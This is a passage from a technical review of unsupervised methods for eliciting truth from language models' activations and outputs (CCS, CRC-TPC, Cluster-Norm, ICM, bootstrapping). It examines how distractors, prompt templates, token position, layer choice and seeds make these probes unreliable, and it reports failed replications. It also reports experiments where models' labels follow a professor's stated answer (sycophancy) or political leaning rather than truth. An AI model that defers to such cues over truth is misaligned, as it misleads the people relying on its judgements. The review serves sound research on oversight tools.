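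These figures come from a small neural network with a hidden layer of 100 units, whereas CCS normally uses a linear probe. Normalisation gives the affirmative and negated activations the same mean, so a linear probe's weighted sum has the same average in both groups, which makes them hard to separate. A network with a hidden layer can also use differences in the shape of the two groups, which remain after subtracting a mean and rescaling. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes for the other variants they tried, but their numbers are weak evidence about linear probes. Schouten and Bloem's linear probes reached 99% on simple statements about cities, with a different model.

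Training with labels would not necessarily have helped. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained supervised probes on affirmative statements about other subjects. At the last layer, these probes scored 83% on affirmative scientific facts and 41% on negated ones. Adding the affirmative facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score on negated facts only to 53%. The supervised probes had apparently learned a feature that coincides with truth in affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

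#### Competing features that people care about

Canavan and colleagues built datasets in which truth competes with features that plausibly matter in practice. They ran the salience experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and tested both probes and prompting methods. In one of the prompting methods, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, the model labels examples that are then included, with those labels, in later prompts.

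Their first dataset used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to say which was better. The researchers then added one of three features to a solution chosen at random:

- For sycophancy, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as that solution.
- For punctuation, the solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
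- For tense, the solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. With the altered punctuation, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and with the altered tense, most stayed within 2. A method that followed the professor's answer completely would have scored 50%. The published results do not separate the seeds, so the drop could come from every run getting somewhat worse or from some runs following the professor's answer and others ignoring it.

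In the second dataset, LIAR, the distracting feature is political leaning, which did not have to be planted. The dataset consists of political statements rated by PolitiFact fact-checkers, with an added label for political leaning that is uncorrelated with accuracy. One prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, and another asked whether it was factually correct. Under both prompts, the predictions of every method matched political leaning better than factual correctness. The only exception was ensembles that combined many principal components, and only under the factual prompt.

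Results were similar on Civil Comments, a set of reader comments from news sites. Even when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method's labels matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Only bootstrapped prompting followed the prompt. The ensembles that had avoided political leaning on LIAR did not avoid toxicity on Civil Comments.

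LIAR is a hard fact-checking task for a model with 8 billion parameters, so some of the low accuracy on facts may come from gaps in the model's knowledge. Those gaps cannot fully explain the result, because the predictions followed political leaning instead of scattering at random. Still, the difficulty makes LIAR a less clean test of salience than Civil Comments, where the model only has to recognise what a comment contains. For both datasets, Canavan and colleagues infer which feature is more salient from what the methods found, so the circularity in the earlier experiments remains.

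Two further examples come from datasets that the same researchers built for other purposes. One contains sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. In a companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they attribute the low performance of unsupervised methods on this dataset partly to answer length, a feature nobody had deliberately added. The other mixes mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. CCS separated the mathematics from the politics, while bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. They acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic, but a researcher who pools data from several sources could create the same kind of distractor without noticing.

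These experiments partly address the objection about artificial data. They show that natural features can displace the one a researcher wants, but the datasets were chosen deliberately, and nobody has measured how often features compete this way in practice.

### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues propose removing distractors before fitting a probe. Their method, Cluster-Norm, averages the two activations in each contrast pair and clusters the pairs by these averages, using HDBSCAN, which sets the number of clusters automatically. It then applies the usual normalisation within each cluster, subtracting the cluster's own "Yes" mean and "No" mean and rescaling. CCS or CRC-TPC can then be applied to the result as before.

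In the Banana and Shed example, the average of the two texts in a pair is (0, 1, 0) for Banana and (0, −1, 0) for Shed, so the clusters correspond to the two words. Every "positive" text in the Banana cluster has the activation (1, 1, 1), so subtracting the cluster mean reduces all three components to zero, including the product that had survived ordinary normalisation. Truth remains as long as each cluster contains equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, because the effect of truth on the "positive" texts then averages to zero within the cluster.

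The table gives accuracy on the modified IMDb prompts with Mistral-7B. The CCS figures are averages over 50 probes, and the accuracy of a supervised probe serves as the ceiling.

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-Norm | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | CRC-TPC | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
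| Stated opinion | CRC-TPC | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Laurito and colleagues evaluated the probes on test data with ordinary normalisation, so the gains do not depend on assigning new questions to the training clusters. Cluster-Norm usually helped in the five other models too, though less with the stated opinion than with random words. It made the probes on Phi-2 worse with the stated opinion.

The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about which answer is right. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. The assumption could fail because both halves of a pair contain the same question. In a film review task, both contain the review, so the average can reveal its sentiment. If the clusters followed sentiment, every "positive" text in one cluster would be true and every "positive" text in the other would be false. Subtracting the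 cluster means would then remove information about truth along with information about the label.

Cluster-Norm removes whatever is most prominent in the pair averages, on the assumption that this is a distractor and not the property that determines the answer. The gains on IMDb suggest that the clusters there did not mainly follow sentiment. On other data, a researcher could read examples from each cluster to see what they have in common, but would need some knowledge of the task to decide whether that property is a distractor. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method also does not separate knowledge stored in the model from what a character in the prompt would say.

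Canavan and colleagues tried Cluster-Norm on the mathematics problems with the professor's answer, and it did not appreciably improve either CCS or CRC-TPC. One possible reason is that this distractor has no fixed wording. The professor gives a different number each time, unlike "banana", which is the same word in every prompt, and a model has to compare that number with both solutions to work out which one it supports. As a result, the pair averages may not form clusters that correspond to the distractor.

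## Prompt wording, token position and layer

Farquhar and colleagues deliberately added most of their distractors. A researcher who adds none still has to write a prompt and choose which token and layer to read, and these choices can change the result of a run even with a fixed seed.

### Variation across ordinary prompts

Burns and colleagues used several wordings of each task. For news articles, one prompt asks for the topic and another asks which newspaper section would carry the article. Most datasets have 8 to 13 wordings, but QNLI, which asks whether a paragraph answers a question, has five. Burns and colleagues compared CCS with calibrated zero-shot prompting. In zero-shot prompting, the model's answer is the label it assigns the higher probability after reading the question. Calibration moves the threshold between the labels until half of the answers fall on each side. The table gives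 average accuracies in per cent, with the standard deviation across prompts in parentheses.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | CRC-TPC | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 (6.2) | 62.1 (4.1) | 65.7 (4.9) | 79.8 (2.5) |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 (6.0) | 78.5 (3.8) | 77.0 (4.9) | 86.1 (2.2) |
| GPT-J | 56.0 (5.2) | 61.7 (2.5) | 60.8 (3.2) | 78.1 (2.3) |
| T5 | 58.8 (6.1) | 71.5 (3.0) | 68.3 (4.6) | 84.6 (3.1) |
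| UnifiedQA | 80.4 (7.1) | 82.1 (2.7) | 78.8 (3.0) | 89.8 (1.9) |
| T0 | 90.5 (2.7) | 77.6 (3.3) | 65.3 (6.8) | 90.5 (2.1) |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 (6.1) | 71.2 (3.2) | 70.1 (4.1) | 83.7 (2.4) |

On average, the spread for CCS is about half that of calibrated zero-shot prompting. T0 is the exception, but its training data covered nine of the ten datasets. The supervised probe also varies by 2.4 points, so much of the remaining spread for CCS may come from wordings that make the questions harder for any probe.

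Even with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, a poor choice of prompt can noticeably lower the accuracy of CCS. If the accuracies of nine prompts follow a normal distribution, the best and the worst differ by about three standard deviations on average. The expected gap is 9.5 points for CCS and 18 points for calibrated zero-shot prompting.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting a list of questions with absurd answers before the usual prompt. One answer placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. With UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. On DeBERTa, however, CCS lost about three points and zero-shot prompting lost less than one. A list with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop on UnifiedQA may be due more to the unfamiliar format than to the model imitating false answers.

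### Three templates for TruthfulQA

Farquhar and colleagues found that the prompt mattered a good deal on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each text in their experiment contains a question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. They compared three templates:

- The default template contains nothing else.
- The literal template begins with instructions to take each question literally, research the answer carefully and avoid common myths.
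- The professor template presents the same instructions as ones that a Professor Smith received.

The researchers who created TruthfulQA wrote the professor text and found that it improved the answers a model generates. A practitioner could easily have picked any of the three.

On Chinchilla-70B, the unsupervised methods did poorly with the default template and better with the other two, with the largest gains for CRC-TPC and k-means. True and false answers also formed clearer groups in plots of the activations with those two templates. Results on the other models were less systematic. Most scores on T5-11B stayed near chance with every template, while k-means on T5-FLAN-XXL did clearly better with the professor template. An appendix to the paper describes the results for both models as similar to Chinchilla's, though, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends.

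An instruction to read questions literally may affect whether the model evaluates the answer at all while it reads, and unsupervised methods depend on that evaluation. On TruthfulQA the instruction may even change which answer is right, since a question about a superstition can have one answer in folklore and another in fact. Farquhar and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they argue that the instruction should make no difference to a method that detects truth. Choosing a template without an answer key is still a practical problem. Farquhar and colleagues had a key and could see that the default template was the worst of the three, but without it they would have had no particular reason to avoid that template.

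### Why the prompt matters in one study and not the other

Burns and colleagues measured the spread they report by testing a single pooled probe on different wordings. They also normalised the activations for each prompt separately, which removes the average effect of its wording. Farquhar and colleagues fitted new probes for each template, so changing the template could change the learned direction.

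Suppose, as an invented example, that truth and a distractor lie along the same two directions under prompts A and B. The differences between the two halves of each pair have a variance of 4 along truth and 1 along the distractor under A, and 2 and 3 under B. CRC-TPC picks the direction with more variance, so separate fits find truth under A, with 100% accuracy, and the distractor under B, with 50% accuracy. If the researcher pools equal numbers of questions from both prompts, the variances average 3 and 2, so the single probe finds truth and scores 100% under either prompt.

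Pooling can also make the probe fail consistently. If the distractor's variance under B were 6 instead of 3, the pooled averages would be 3 for truth and 3.5 for the distractor. The probe would score 50% under both prompts, and the spread would again be zero.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) draws the same distinction between refitting a probe and testing a frozen one. It cites an analysis in which researchers fitted about 2,000 probes under various contrasts between system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and scored them on one fixed validation set. The choice of contrast accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. CCS uses contrasts between answers rather than instructions, so the figure does not carry over to CCS, but it shows how strongly the text used for fitting can affect a probe.

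Pooling may be only part of the explanation. Farquhar and colleagues got similar results on IMDb, BoolQ and DBpedia whether they fitted probes to one template or to several at once. A single template did slightly worse on BoolQ with two of the three models, and slightly better on IMDb with Chinchilla, where it also reduced the variation across seeds. They did not report pooling the three TruthfulQA templates, which would test the explanation directly.

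Most of Burns and colleagues' prompts reword the same request, whereas the literal and professor templates add an instruction. Poulis and colleagues studied a related difference by fitting supervised probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some to bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and others to the same statements inside a prompt that asks whether they are correct. For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles. Different wordings of the request gave directions close to one another. Rewording a request may therefore matter much less than adding one. This result applies only loosely to the TruthfulQA templates, because even the default one asks whether the answer is true.

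### Which token the probe reads

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger added text after the answer, so that the last token was no longer the answer. On GPT-J's last layer, adding a full stop did not change CCS's accuracy, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made it much worse. Eight layers earlier, CCS was more accurate with these endings than at the last layer, and about as accurate without them. On UnifiedQA's encoder, the endings did not affect accuracy at either layer.

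Roger tentatively suggests that GPT-J's last layer holds mainly what the model needs to predict the next token, so information about truth may disappear from that layer when something else determines the token. This explanation fits the ending "That's right!" better than "Mark for this question:", because a mark should depend on whether the answer was right. Roger acknowledged that it also doesn't explain why a supervised probe did as well as ever at the last layer. That result means truth was still linearly readable there. The endings probably made it less prominent, which would mislead CCS but not a probe trained on labels.

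Encoders may be less sensitive to position because each token's activation can draw on the whole text. In GPT-J, it can draw only on that token and earlier ones. Burns and colleagues tried a prompt for DeBERTa, an encoder, that states the sentiment in an opening sentence before the review. CCS, still reading the last token, scored 93.7% on Amazon, about the same as with the label at the end. A zero-shot method adapted to this format scored only 71.6%. But this test used one easy dataset, and Llama and Chinchilla have the same restriction as GPT-J.

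Schouten and Bloem compared the answer word with the full stop after it in Llama-2-7b. The halves of a pair contain different answer words but the same full stop, so any difference at the full stop must come from earlier tokens. The table shows which of the top five principal components of the differences predicted truth best at each position, and its accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Best component at the answer word | Best component at the full stop |
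|---|---|---|
| comparisons | 1 (100) | 4 (94) |
| sp_en_trans | 1 (98) | 1 (99) |
| cities | 1 (99) | 2 (97) |
| amazon | 1 (94) | 2 (92) |
| imdb | 1 (87) | 1 (87) |
| ent_bank | 1 (82) | 1 (86) |
| snli | 1 and 3 (77 each) | 1 (81) |
| copa | 2 (71) | 5 (65) |
| rte | 2 (68) | 2 (66) |

The accuracy of the best component differs by at most six points between the answer word and the full stop, but its rank often changes. CRC-TPC always uses component 1, so this change in rank can make it succeed at one position and fail at the other. For CCS, the better position depends on the dataset. On snli the worst seed does far better at the full stop, while on copa the best seed does far better at the answer word.

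The words just before the probed token can matter more than the token itself. Poulis and colleagues asked for an evaluation of each statement and put "Answer:" after the statement. Replacing the colon with a full stop hardly changed the direction of their supervised probes, but removing the word "Answer" while keeping the request brought the direction back close to the one for bare statements. The request also had an effect, since the direction moved less when they kept the cue but replaced the request with a nonsense sentence or "Read the following sentence" than it did with a real request.

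Chat models complicate comparisons further because they wrap each turn of a conversation in formatting tokens. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that the header before the assistant's reply takes several tokens in Llama but is short in Gemma. Counting back three tokens from the end therefore gives a different kind of token in each family, so an apparent difference between models may come from the token's position in the template.

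### Which layer the probe reads

Wen and colleagues tested CCS on school mathematics, TruthfulQA and Alpaca, and found that its accuracy varied significantly by layer. The best layers reached only 67% on the mathematics and 63% on TruthfulQA. They report an error of at most 0.3 points on any of the three tasks. They do not define this error for CCS, but if it measures variation between runs, a researcher could repeat CCS at one layer, get nearly the same accuracy each time and still miss a much better layer.

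Farquhar and colleagues found that results on Chinchilla depended little on the layer, and that layer 30 of 80 was often a good choice. The tasks may account for much of the contrast. They compared layers on IMDb, BoolQ and DBpedia, and the unsupervised methods did well on two of these with ordinary prompts. The choice of layer matters little if truth is the most prominent feature at most layers, but if another feature is nearly as prominent, a small change from one layer to the next can reverse their order. The models also differ, so the published results can't show how much of the contrast is due to the tasks.

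Which layer counts as a "middle" layer depends on whether one considers the whole network or only the encoder. Burns and colleagues report that CCS worked better in the middle of UnifiedQA than at the end, while Roger found the last layer best. The two findings are compatible because Roger looked only at the encoder, whose last layer is in the middle of the whole network. CCS was robust to the absurd answers when it used the encoder's activations, but with the decoder's activations its accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as that of zero-shot prompting.

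#### Early layers and negation

Poulis and colleagues trained a supervised probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. Probes from the middle layers generalised well to negated statements. Because the probes were supervised, these results show what can be learned from each layer, not what an unsupervised method would learn.

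As in Vicidomini's small model, a general truth direction competes with a polarity-dependent one, along which true and false statements swap sides under negation. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. Each accounted for about 33% at layer 12, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more.

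An early probe that got every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong would have an accuracy of 50% on an equal mixture of the two. Folding would hide this failure on a test set of only negated statements, because it turns an AUROC of 0 into 1.

CCS might make the same mistake, depending on how the researcher builds the contrast pairs. Both the general and the polarity-dependent directions separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia", so the CCS loss does not favour the general one. Only the general direction separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is not in France", and the consistency loss would penalise a probe that gave both of these sentences the same confident answer. Pairs built by negation should therefore protect CCS from this error at early layers, but Poulis and colleagues did not test this because they did not fit CCS probes.

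The best layer also depends on the task. Supervised probes could detect the truth of simple facts in early to middle layers, but for arithmetic they needed later layers. At layer 12, the probe for equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an AUROC of only about 0.65. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that supervised probes were most accurate in the middle layers for every model and dataset it covers. A middle layer is therefore a sensible default, although it may be too early for arithmetic.

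### Making these choices without an answer key

Researchers with labelled data can tune these choices in the ordinary way. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared layers, three types of supervised probe and three ways of using the tokens, ranking the options by how well the probes transferred between labelled datasets. For Llama-3.3-70B, it chose logistic regression at layer 33 on activations averaged over the tokens. For the other models, it kept logistic regression and token averaging and tuned only the layer.

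Unsupervised methods have no comparable test of whether a setting is right. Nine prompts, two token positions and 32 layers make 576 combinations, and CCS can return confident labels for any of them. Its requirement that two probabilities sum to one gives no reason to prefer the full stop to the answer word, or layer 16 to layer 12. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that even a well-motivated loss does not make the resulting classifier principled, because the outcome depends on choices the loss does not determine.

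Researchers also cannot rely on the prompt to specify the target, as Canavan and colleagues found with political leaning and toxicity. A prompt can change the result in unintended ways and still fail to direct the method towards truth.

One option is to borrow settings from tasks that have labels. Canavan and colleagues fixed the layer using mathematics problems, and Roger's advice to use intermediate layers in GPT models is also based on labelled tests. This works only if the same settings suit the unlabelled questions, and they may not, even when the questions are closely related. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, the truth of "The city of Paris is in France" could be read from early layers, but the truth of statements about how many of five listed cities are in Germany could be read only from late ones, although both kinds of statement draw on the same knowledge of where cities are.

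## Searches in which the model labels its own data

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) requires choosing a prompt but not a layer or token position, because it does not read activations. It involves much more randomness than CCS, since an ICM seed affects every step of a search that can run for thousands of steps, while a CCS seed usually fixes one starting vector.

### How ICM scores a set of labels

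To test how well the model can guess a label from the others, ICM hides that label, puts all the other labelled examples in the prompt, and computes the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of labelled examples, and $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$. The sum is close to zero when the model assigns every label a high probability and strongly negative when it assigns the labels low probabilities.

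A second term counts contradictions. The function $c$ equals 1 when two labels break a stated rule and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_i \sum_j c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j), \qquad U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

Wen and colleagues search for the highest possible $U$, starting with $\alpha = 50$. On Alpaca, the rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.

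They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 must have different labels, and so must statements 3 and 4, which leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. The table uses invented probabilities to show the scores for three of these four and for a labelling in which every statement is marked true.

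| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | $\mathcal{P}_\theta$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ with $\alpha = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first row is the labelling that Wen and colleagues expect to score well. The second row reverses every label. It also breaks no rule, but it conflicts with what the model has learned about the word "harmless". ICM can therefore distinguish the true group from the false one, which CCS cannot do, so ICM's accuracy needs no folding.

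In this example, the constant labelling has the highest mutual predictability, and it still has the highest score after the penalty. Each contradictory pair lowers the score by only 2 points, because the double sum counts the pair once in each order, and the penalty would change which labelling scores highest only if $\alpha$ were below about 18.5. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so they added a step that repairs them directly.

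### The search and its random choices

ICM builds up the labelled set one example at a time. After the start, it repeats the other four steps in the table.

| Step | What ICM does | What chance decides |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Gives random labels to eight examples and repairs any contradictions | Which eight examples, and which labels |
| Choose | Draws an example, which may already have a label | Which example comes up |
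| Label | Picks the label that the model finds most likely given the others | Nothing directly, though the order of examples in the prompt may matter |
| Repair | Draws a contradictory pair, tries every consistent way of labelling it and picks the one with the highest score | Which pair comes up first |
| Accept or reject | Keeps the new set if its score is higher, and sometimes if it is lower | Whether a lower-scoring set survives |

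Starting with eight labels is a compromise between starting with none and labelling the whole dataset. With no starting labels, the model lacks the context to understand the task and performs close to chance. When Wen and colleagues started from random or zero-shot labels for the whole dataset, the search often got stuck near that poor start. In the second step, an unlabelled example that shares a rule with a labelled one can have 100 times the usual weight in the draw, so the second half of a pair tends to follow soon after the first. In a test with 128 examples, the search took between 2.0 and 3.9 steps per example, depending on the dataset.

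The last step borrows from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad moves early on so that it doesn't get stuck. If the new labels lower the score by an amount $|\Delta|$, ICM keeps them with probability $e^{-|\Delta|/T}$. The temperature $T$ falls with the number of steps $n$:

$$T = \max\left(0.01,\ \frac{10}{1 + 0.99 \log n}\right)$$

The next table shows the chance that ICM keeps a change that lowers mutual predictability by 0.1 and adds no contradiction.

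| Step | Temperature | Chance with $\alpha = 50$ | Chance with $\alpha = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 61% | 82% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 6% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2% | 21% |

Wen and colleagues sometimes reduce $\alpha$ to 20 or 30 because the search rejects too many labels at 50. They base this decision on search speed, without looking at validation data. But a lower $\alpha$ also makes the search more random, so two researchers who tune it differently may see different amounts of variation between seeds.

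### Evidence that the search is stable

Wen and colleagues report averages and spreads over three runs. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of models trained on either ICM's labels or a reference set of labels. In the gender task, the model has to pick which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0 ± 0.8 | 78.1 ± 0.5 (correct labels) |
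| TruthfulQA | 90.9 ± 0.6 | 92.0 ± 1.0 (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | 68.0 ± 0.7 | 65.5 ± 0.6 (one human label each) |
| Gender | 79.7 ± 0.4 | 80.5 ± 0.3 (correct labels) |

All the ICM spreads are below one point and about as large as those for the reference labels, which involve no search. Either the search adds very little variation, or the three runs shared one set of ICM labels and differed only in the later steps. The published description is consistent with both explanations. Even three full searches would be too few to rule out frequent failures. However, one of the co-authors independently reproduced the findings with different code and the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

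Wen and colleagues tested the seed's effect more directly by comparing correct, random and entirely wrong starting labels on TruthfulQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Random labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variance. Entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately but did not make it collapse, which they attribute to the search's ability to revisit earlier labels. Eight random yes-or-no labels have a 1 in 256 chance of all being wrong, so an ordinary seed would rarely start that badly. The test covers only one dataset and does not control the later random choices.

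Removing the consistency rule affected some datasets much more than others. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell moderately and the search rarely gave every example the same label, whereas on Alpaca it almost always did. Wen and colleagues found that without the rule, the best runs were often as good as before, but the variance was higher. This suggests that a run either finds the intended concept or collapses to a single label, and that the task determines how often each happens.

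To train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, they replaced this search with a version that can handle long examples. It labels the whole dataset with the model's own zero-shot predictions, splits the data at random into parts, and relabels each part with a copy of the model fine-tuned on the others. It resolves contradictions in favor of the most confident prediction in each group. It uses no random starting labels or annealing, but the split and the fine-tuning still involve chance. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, but a single assistant cannot show how much runs vary.

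### Attempts to reproduce the results

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce ICM's results on Alpaca and the gender task. They used the official code and confirmed their settings with the original researchers. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

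A score of 46% on fewer than 256 labels is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Random new labels would normally have caused a smaller drop. For instance, if accuracy had peaked after 100 examples, adding 156 random labels would have left it at about 60%. Unless the peak came very early, the search must have overturned many correct labels or got most of the new ones wrong. On the gender task, the final 60% was also well below the model's zero-shot score of 75%, though differences in the prompt may explain part of the gap.

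Shrivastava and colleagues found a flaw in the official prompts, which ended with a space. Llama's tokenizer usually attaches a space to the beginning of the next word, so a trailing space makes the model more likely to continue with a number than a word. Removing the space improved accuracy, but the original experiments had used the same format, so the flaw cannot explain why the replication did worse. The researchers did not identify the cause or estimate how often the search fails.

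More runs of ICM would take a lot of compute. To score a set, ICM runs the model once for every example in it, so labelling $n$ examples takes at least about $n^2/2$ model runs. That is roughly 33,000 for 256 examples and 3.3 million for the 2,560 in the original TruthfulQA training set. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four H200 graphics processors to label 256 examples. They also note that stopping a run at its peak would be unfair without labels to show where the peak is.

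Other researchers have used ICM successfully on moral judgements. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested it with four base models. On 2,024 examples from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. ICM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 67% to 96% on everyday moral scenarios from a second benchmark, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant.

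These results show that the search can succeed on datasets much larger than 256 examples. Alizadeh and colleagues varied the models and tasks but did not report how much scores varied across seeds, so a score of 60% could mean that the concept is hard to elicit or that the search partly failed. The studies suggest that ICM's reliability depends on the task or on some setup detail that nobody has identified.

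### Ground truth in the TruthfulQA rule

Wen and colleagues describe the consistency rule for TruthfulQA as "two different answers cannot both be true". According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule that Wen and colleagues actually used depends on the answer key. Two answers to the same question must receive the same label if their labels in the key match, and opposite labels if they differ.

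One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host its country's government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all of which are wrong. The stated rule would still allow one of the four to be labelled true, but the rule in use requires all four to have the same label, so a model that recognises one wrong answer also labels the others correctly. Labelling all four true is also contradictory, since only one city can be the biggest, and this may lower the mutual predictability of those labels.

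The rule can make weak judgements look strong. Suppose a model judges each of five answers correctly 70% of the time, and its errors are independent. If the rule makes any one label determine the other four, and the majority of the judgements decides, all five labels are right 84% of the time. The rule also removes most of the ways seeds could differ, because it permits only two labellings of a question with six answers instead of 64.

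The leak therefore weakens the 90.9% on TruthfulQA as evidence of both accuracy and stability. But it probably doesn't explain most of the result, because Wen and colleagues lost only a moderate amount of accuracy when they dropped the rule. A small GitHub replication by mychiffonn, *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, did worse without the repair step. Four runs on 100 TruthfulQA examples scored between 56% and 60%, below the base model's zero-shot score of about 65%. The replication used different models and a very small sample, so it is weak evidence against the original ablation.

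### How much simpler methods achieve

To find out which parts of ICM matter, Shrivastava and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same datasets. They measured how far each method closed the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with a prompt full of correctly labelled examples.

The simplest method puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This closed between 53% and 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example came within one point of correct labels. On GSM8K, random labels reached about 61%, compared with about 68% for correct labels. Even with wrong labels, the examples apparently help by showing the model what the task is and how to answer. On the gender task, however, random labels made the model clearly worse than zero-shot.

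Bootstrapping goes further, in three steps:

1. The model labels a random subset of the data zero-shot.
2. Eight of these predictions, half of them "True" and half "False", go into each prompt that the model uses to label a second subset.
3. Predictions from the second round fill prompts with 128 examples, which the model uses to label the test questions.

Adding a consistency repair after each round raised the share of the gap closed to between 83% and 100%. For fine-tuning, where the gap is between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels, the share was 91% to 99%. The TruthfulQA results may benefit from the leak, because the simpler methods used the same rule for comparison. Keeping only the most confident predictions helped TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference after several. Starting from predictions made with random labels instead of zero-shot predictions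 also made little difference, so this method seems fairly insensitive to its starting point.

The compute needed for bootstrapping grows in proportion to the number of examples, and labelling 1,000 examples with up to 128 in the prompt took about 40 minutes on one of the datasets. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping in their tests because its labels were about as accurate as ICM's and took much less compute to produce.

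If random labels close most of the gap on a dataset, a small spread between ICM runs there shows little about the search, because runs with quite different labels could still produce similar test accuracy. Harder tasks would test stability better. Wen and colleagues include one task on which ICM fails, an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, but ICM could not be expected to find this preference with any seed, because nothing in the prompt reveals it.

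Shrivastava and colleagues also built a probe inspired by mutual predictability. It performed about as well as CCS and often came close to a supervised probe. They suggest that both methods reward a wide margin between two groups, as the confidence loss does in CCS. So ICM and CCS may favour similar features, even though ICM works with predictions and CCS with activations.

### How early errors persist or fade

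In both ICM and bootstrapping, the labels already in the prompt influence the labels the model assigns next. Suppose a share $q$ of the labels in the prompt is correct, and the model labels new examples with accuracy $f(q)$. If those new labels fill the next prompt, the model's accuracy in the next round is $f(f(q))$, and so on.

Early errors fade if accuracy depends only weakly on the labels in the prompt. In a hypothetical case where accuracy is $f(q) = 0.6 + 0.3q$ and $q$ is the fraction of prompt labels that are correct, starting with every label wrong gives accuracies of 60%, 78% and 83% in the first three rounds. Starting with every label right gives 90%, 87% and 86%. Both approach 86%, so the seed soon has little effect on accuracy.

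Errors persist if the model mostly copies whatever pattern the prompt contains. The function

$$f(q) = \frac{q^2}{q^2 + (1-q)^2}$$

turns 60% into 69%, 84% and 96%, but it turns 40% into 31%, 16% and 4%. Eight random labels have a 36% chance of being mostly right and the same chance of being mostly wrong. Seeds would then split about evenly between the correct labelling and its reverse.

Most of the evidence suggests that results depend only weakly on the starting labels, at least with short prompts. Starting from random labels worked almost as well as starting from correct ones on Alpaca, and ICM recovered from eight wrong labels on TruthfulQA. But it also matters which labels are wrong. Wen and colleagues flipped some correct labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with this set did substantially worse than models prompted with ICM's labels, probably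 because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. Errors that fit this understanding are also hard to correct, since the model will tend to predict them again. These systematic errors can therefore persist after random early mistakes fade, and they may be the same for every seed.

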